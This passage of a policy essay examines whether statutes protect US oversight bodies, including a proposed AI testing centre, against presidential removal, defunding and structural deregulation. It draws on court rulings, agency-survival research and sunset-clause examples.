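The members of the statutory privacy board lasted only a week longer than those of the cyber board. The statute still made some difference. The privacy board kept a staff with access to classified information and could still publish, and its dismissed members could sue under the statute.

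### Who can dismiss the overseers

In May 2025 a district court ruled that the removals from the privacy board were unlawful. The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended that ruling in July. It said the question was whether Congress had restricted the president's power to remove members at all. Congress had given members fixed terms but had not listed grounds for dismissal, so they had to argue that the board's independence implied some protection from removal. The appeals judges then put the case on hold until the Supreme Court had decided a larger one, according to the case history *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025).

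That case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). By law, the president could dismiss its members only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump fired two Democratic commissioners in March 2025 without alleging any of these. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that this protection was unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to remove those who exercise it on the president's behalf. The court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the FTC's protection. After that decision, Congress created many agencies expecting them to have some independence from the White House, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

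The dissenting justices, led by Sonia Sotomayor, replied that the Constitution does not mention removal and that the founders disagreed about it. They also asked why the Federal Reserve should be treated differently. The court had upheld its governors' protection from removal the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition".

The justices have since declined to hear two more removal cases, one from the board that hears federal employees' appeals (Law360, *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*) and one from the labour relations board (Law360, *Justices Won't Test NLRB Firing Protections After Slaughter*). The privacy board's case remains open. Hannah James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the appeals court on 13 November to side with the dismissed members. Four days later,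 a panel was considering removals at two little-known boards, according to Birle (2026), in *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*. The privacy board was probably one of them.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes the court's statement that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. The privacy board reviews the government and cannot issue binding rules or fine anyone, so its members have a better argument on this point than the FTC's did. But they could win that argument and still lose the case if the judges decide that Congress never protected them from removal.

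An AI testing body would fall somewhere between the privacy board and the FTC. It would be more like the privacy board if it only evaluated models with their developers' consent, and more like the FTC if it could demand documents or fine developers. Senator Ed Markey's proposed Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations, which Johnson (2026) describes in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, would be hard to classify. Its five Senate-confirmed members would serve five-year terms, with no more than three from one party. They could subpoena witnesses but could not assign legal fault. Their power to compel evidence from private companies might be enough to let a president dismiss all five.

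Under the main House bill, the commerce secretary would appoint the director of the US testing centre. That would probably make the director an "inferior officer", someone with limited authority who answers to a superior. The Supreme Court has twice allowed Congress to restrict the dismissal of certain officials appointed by a department head. But the Congressional Research Service says that *Slaughter* may have cast doubt on those precedents, so a clause protecting the director from dismissal might not survive a legal challenge.

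According to the same analysis, Congress can still require Senate confirmation, a quorum, or a supermajority vote before an agency acts. Because these rules make action harder, they suit agencies whose misuse of power is the main worry, and suit a watchdog much less. The privacy board lost its quorum after two dismissals and a departure, and could not start new projects. A duty to test and publish by fixed dates would work better for AI oversight, since the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. The president could still replace the director, but the new director would have the same deadlines.

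### How long agencies, orders and programmes last

Three bodies are too few to show what usually happens. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman looked at 175 federal organisations that existed in 1923 and found that 148, or 85%, still existed in 1973.

David Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, followed US agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 62% of them had ended, a very different result from Kaufman's. Much of the gap is explained by the difference in samples. Kaufman's 175 organisations had already survived to 1923, some for more than a century, so an agency founded in 1930 and closed in 1950 would not be among them. Lewis's figure is the better guide for a new AI body because he counted agencies from their creation and so included those that closed early.

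Researchers usually express such results as a hazard rate, the chance that something that exists at the start of a period will end during it. If 10 of 100 agencies close in the first year and nine of the remaining 90 close in the second, the hazard rate is 10% in both years.

Lewis's 62% can be turned into a rough annual hazard. If Congress and presidents had created the agencies at an even pace, the average agency would have been founded about 26 years before the end of the study. Treat every agency as if it had faced 26 years of the same yearly risk, *h*. Since 38% survived:

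(1 − *h*)^26 = 0.38, so *h* ≈ 0.037, or 3.7% a year

The same calculation for Kaufman's organisations gives about 0.3% a year. A full calculation using each agency's own dates would probably give a somewhat higher figure for Lewis's agencies. At a risk of 3.7% a year, about 86 of 100 agencies would survive a four-year presidential term. If a hostile government doubled that risk, about 74 would survive.

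The risk seems to depend on who governs. Lewis found that political turnover made agencies more likely to end, as people who had not created them came to power. Sharece Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, studied how long executive orders issued between 1937 and 2013 remained in force. She found that an order was more vulnerable when the sitting president was ideologically further from the president who had signed it. Presidents revoke only some of their predecessors' orders, which is consistent with Biden's 2021 cyber order surviving while his AI order ended immediately.

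Statutory programmes are also exposed to elections, though to elections for Congress more than for the presidency. In *After Enactment*, Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010) traced every federal domestic programme established between 1971 and 2003. Legislators were more likely to end a programme or cut its spending the more the party make-up of their Congress differed from that of the Congress that had enacted it.

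All such counts depend on what researchers treat as the end of a body. The American testing centre has had three names since 2023, so someone working from a list of names could wrongly record two closures. Recording a defunct body as one that still exists is a more serious mistake for oversight. A researcher who looked only at the law would make that mistake with the Office of Technology Assessment, which no longer operates but still has its statute.

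### Does the statute protect, or the coalition behind it?

If bodies created by statute last longer than those created by executive action, the reason may be a selection effect, in which popular policies become statutes, rather than the law itself. A president needs broad support in Congress to get a statute but can sign an order without it.

Suppose 100 popular bodies each face a 2% yearly risk of closing and 100 contested ones each face a 10% risk, regardless of legal form. Congress passes statutes for all the popular bodies, while the contested ones get executive orders. After eight years, about 85 of the statutory bodies and 43 of the others are left. An observer would see statutory bodies surviving about twice as often, but the difference would come entirely from their popularity.

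The three modern studies cannot settle how much a statute adds to survival. Thrower compares executive orders with one another, and Berry, Burden and Howell compare programmes that all went through Congress. In both studies, politics affects how long something lasts even though the legal form stays the same. This is good evidence that coalitions matter, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a statute. Lewis's data are more useful here because they include agencies created by Congress and agencies created by presidents or departments. In his 2003 book, *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design*, he also found that agencies designed to be more insulated from the president tended to last longer. But legislators choose which agencies to insulate, and they may choose the ones they care about most.

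Policies that presidents keep reversing offer a way around this problem. New presidents changed the order on union notices for federal contractors' employees in 1993, 2001 and 2009, and each time the president's party lacked the 60 senators that most bills need. If the first President Bush's rule had been a statute, Clinton would have needed Republican votes to remove it in February 1993, and his successors would have faced the same obstacle. The policy would have had the same divided support but been harder to reverse.

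This is one policy, chosen because presidents reversed it so often, so it cannot show what happens on average. But it makes it hard to believe that coalitions explain everything. A statute seems to give the most protection in the first months of a new administration, when a policy's opponents have won the presidency but not enough of Congress. It protects much less when they have won both, and Congress can always defund a statutory body, as it did the technology office.

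### Weakening an agency without abolishing it

*Structural Deregulation*, a *Harvard Law Review* article by Jody Freeman and Sharon Jacobs (2021), provides a term for what happened to the privacy board and the cyber board. Structural deregulation damages an agency's capacity to do its job while leaving its statutory task in place, whereas ordinary deregulation changes the rules an agency makes. Presidents and their appointees can do this by leaving posts empty, running an agency through acting heads, sidelining its experts, moving its resources elsewhere, overloading it with unproductive work or attacking its reputation.

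Moving an office can have the same effect as cutting it. In 2019 the Interior Department began moving most of the Washington headquarters of the Bureau of Land Management, which looks after federal land, to offices in the West. Of the 328 employees whose jobs were to move, 287 had retired or found other work by the end of 2020, though Congress had not changed the bureau's duties. The next administration brought the headquarters back to Washington but could not replace the lost experience as quickly.

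Freeman and Jacobs argue that the law deals poorly with this method. A court can review the repeal of a regulation because the agency must publish the repeal and give reasons for it. Courts have much more trouble reviewing many separate decisions about hiring, budgets and office space, none of which formally changes anyone's rights. Congress and the public may notice only when the agency's output falls.

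Vacancies can also occur without sabotage. Good candidates turn jobs down, the Senate is slow, and presidents are entitled to spend less on work they consider unimportant. A vacancy can result from policy, neglect or bad luck, and it is hard to say which best explains the 2026 vacancies at the US AI testing centre. A test based on motive would therefore be hard to apply. It would be more practical to check whether the body still has enough people to do what the law requires, and whether it does it.

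Federal law normally limits acting service in a Senate-confirmed post to 210 days, with a longer period after an inauguration. The limit does not apply to the head of the testing centre, who needs no confirmation. Congress could set a limit for that post, guarantee the centre a minimum budget, and require it to publish yearly counts of its staff and completed tests. None of these measures would stop a determined president, but the published counts would show a decline while there was still time to reverse it.

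### The case for easy reversal

There is a serious argument that governments should be able to undo oversight easily. People who vote for a candidate promising lighter regulation have a fair claim to get it, and an agency that carries on as before answers to nobody they can vote out. The majority in *Slaughter* relied on this reasoning when it held that officials must be removable to remain "accountable to the President, and the President to the people".

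Voters also elect the Congress that passes statutes, so requiring a new president to persuade legislators before ending a law does not cancel the election result, though it can delay its effects for years. Winning an election is also a much stronger argument for changing policies than for ending measurements. A new government may decide that a given level of risk is acceptable, but voters can judge that decision only if someone is still measuring the risk. Even if a later government restores a testing budget, it cannot go back and test an unreleased model that its developer has since changed or deleted.

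Another reason to keep rules easy to reverse is that some, such as fixed computing thresholds, go out of date as technology changes. American cyber officials raised a similar concern in August 2026 about a proposal to write the national programme for tracking software flaws into law. They warned against rules that would limit the programme's ability to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*), although the proposal could also give it a firmer foundation.

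Legislators can answer much of this objection by fixing the duty in the statute and letting officials define which systems it covers, as H.R. 9363 would. If officials also had to publish each change of definition, their reasons for it, and which models it would exclude, a hostile agency would find it harder to quietly remove the duty by narrowing the definition.

A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, is an older compromise. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson proposed that every law should expire after 19 years. He had calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive when a law passed would be dead by then, and he thought the dead should not bind the living. Madison replied that people could not plan or invest if every law were about to lapse, and that a generation's leaving a law in place could be taken as acceptance.

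The effect of an expiry date depends on how far off it is. Since 1977, Texas has given most of its state agencies an expiry date, usually 12 years away. A commission of legislators and members of the public reviews each agency before that date and recommends whether to keep, change or abolish it. The state has abolished about 40 agencies outright through these reviews and reformed many more. Twelve years would suit a federal AI body better than the three or five in the current House proposals. Because nobody can be elected president more than twice, a 12-year law would normally be in force under at least two presidents before it came up for renewal.

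The main weakness of a sunset clause is that a law can lapse just because legislators fail to renew it in time, as the Defense Production Act did for six weeks in 2025. A review clause avoids this by requiring legislators to hold a hearing and a vote on a fixed date, while the law stays in force unless they repeal it. Legislators are under less pressure to act, since nothing happens if they ignore the date, but for a reporting duty a missed review seems safer than an accidental lapse.

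Expiry dates can also improve a law. When Congress renewed Section 702 for only two years in 2024, it added limits on FBI searches. Legislators preparing for the next deadline, 20 April 2026, could consult a new report that the privacy board's staff had published 18 days earlier, under the board's only remaining member.
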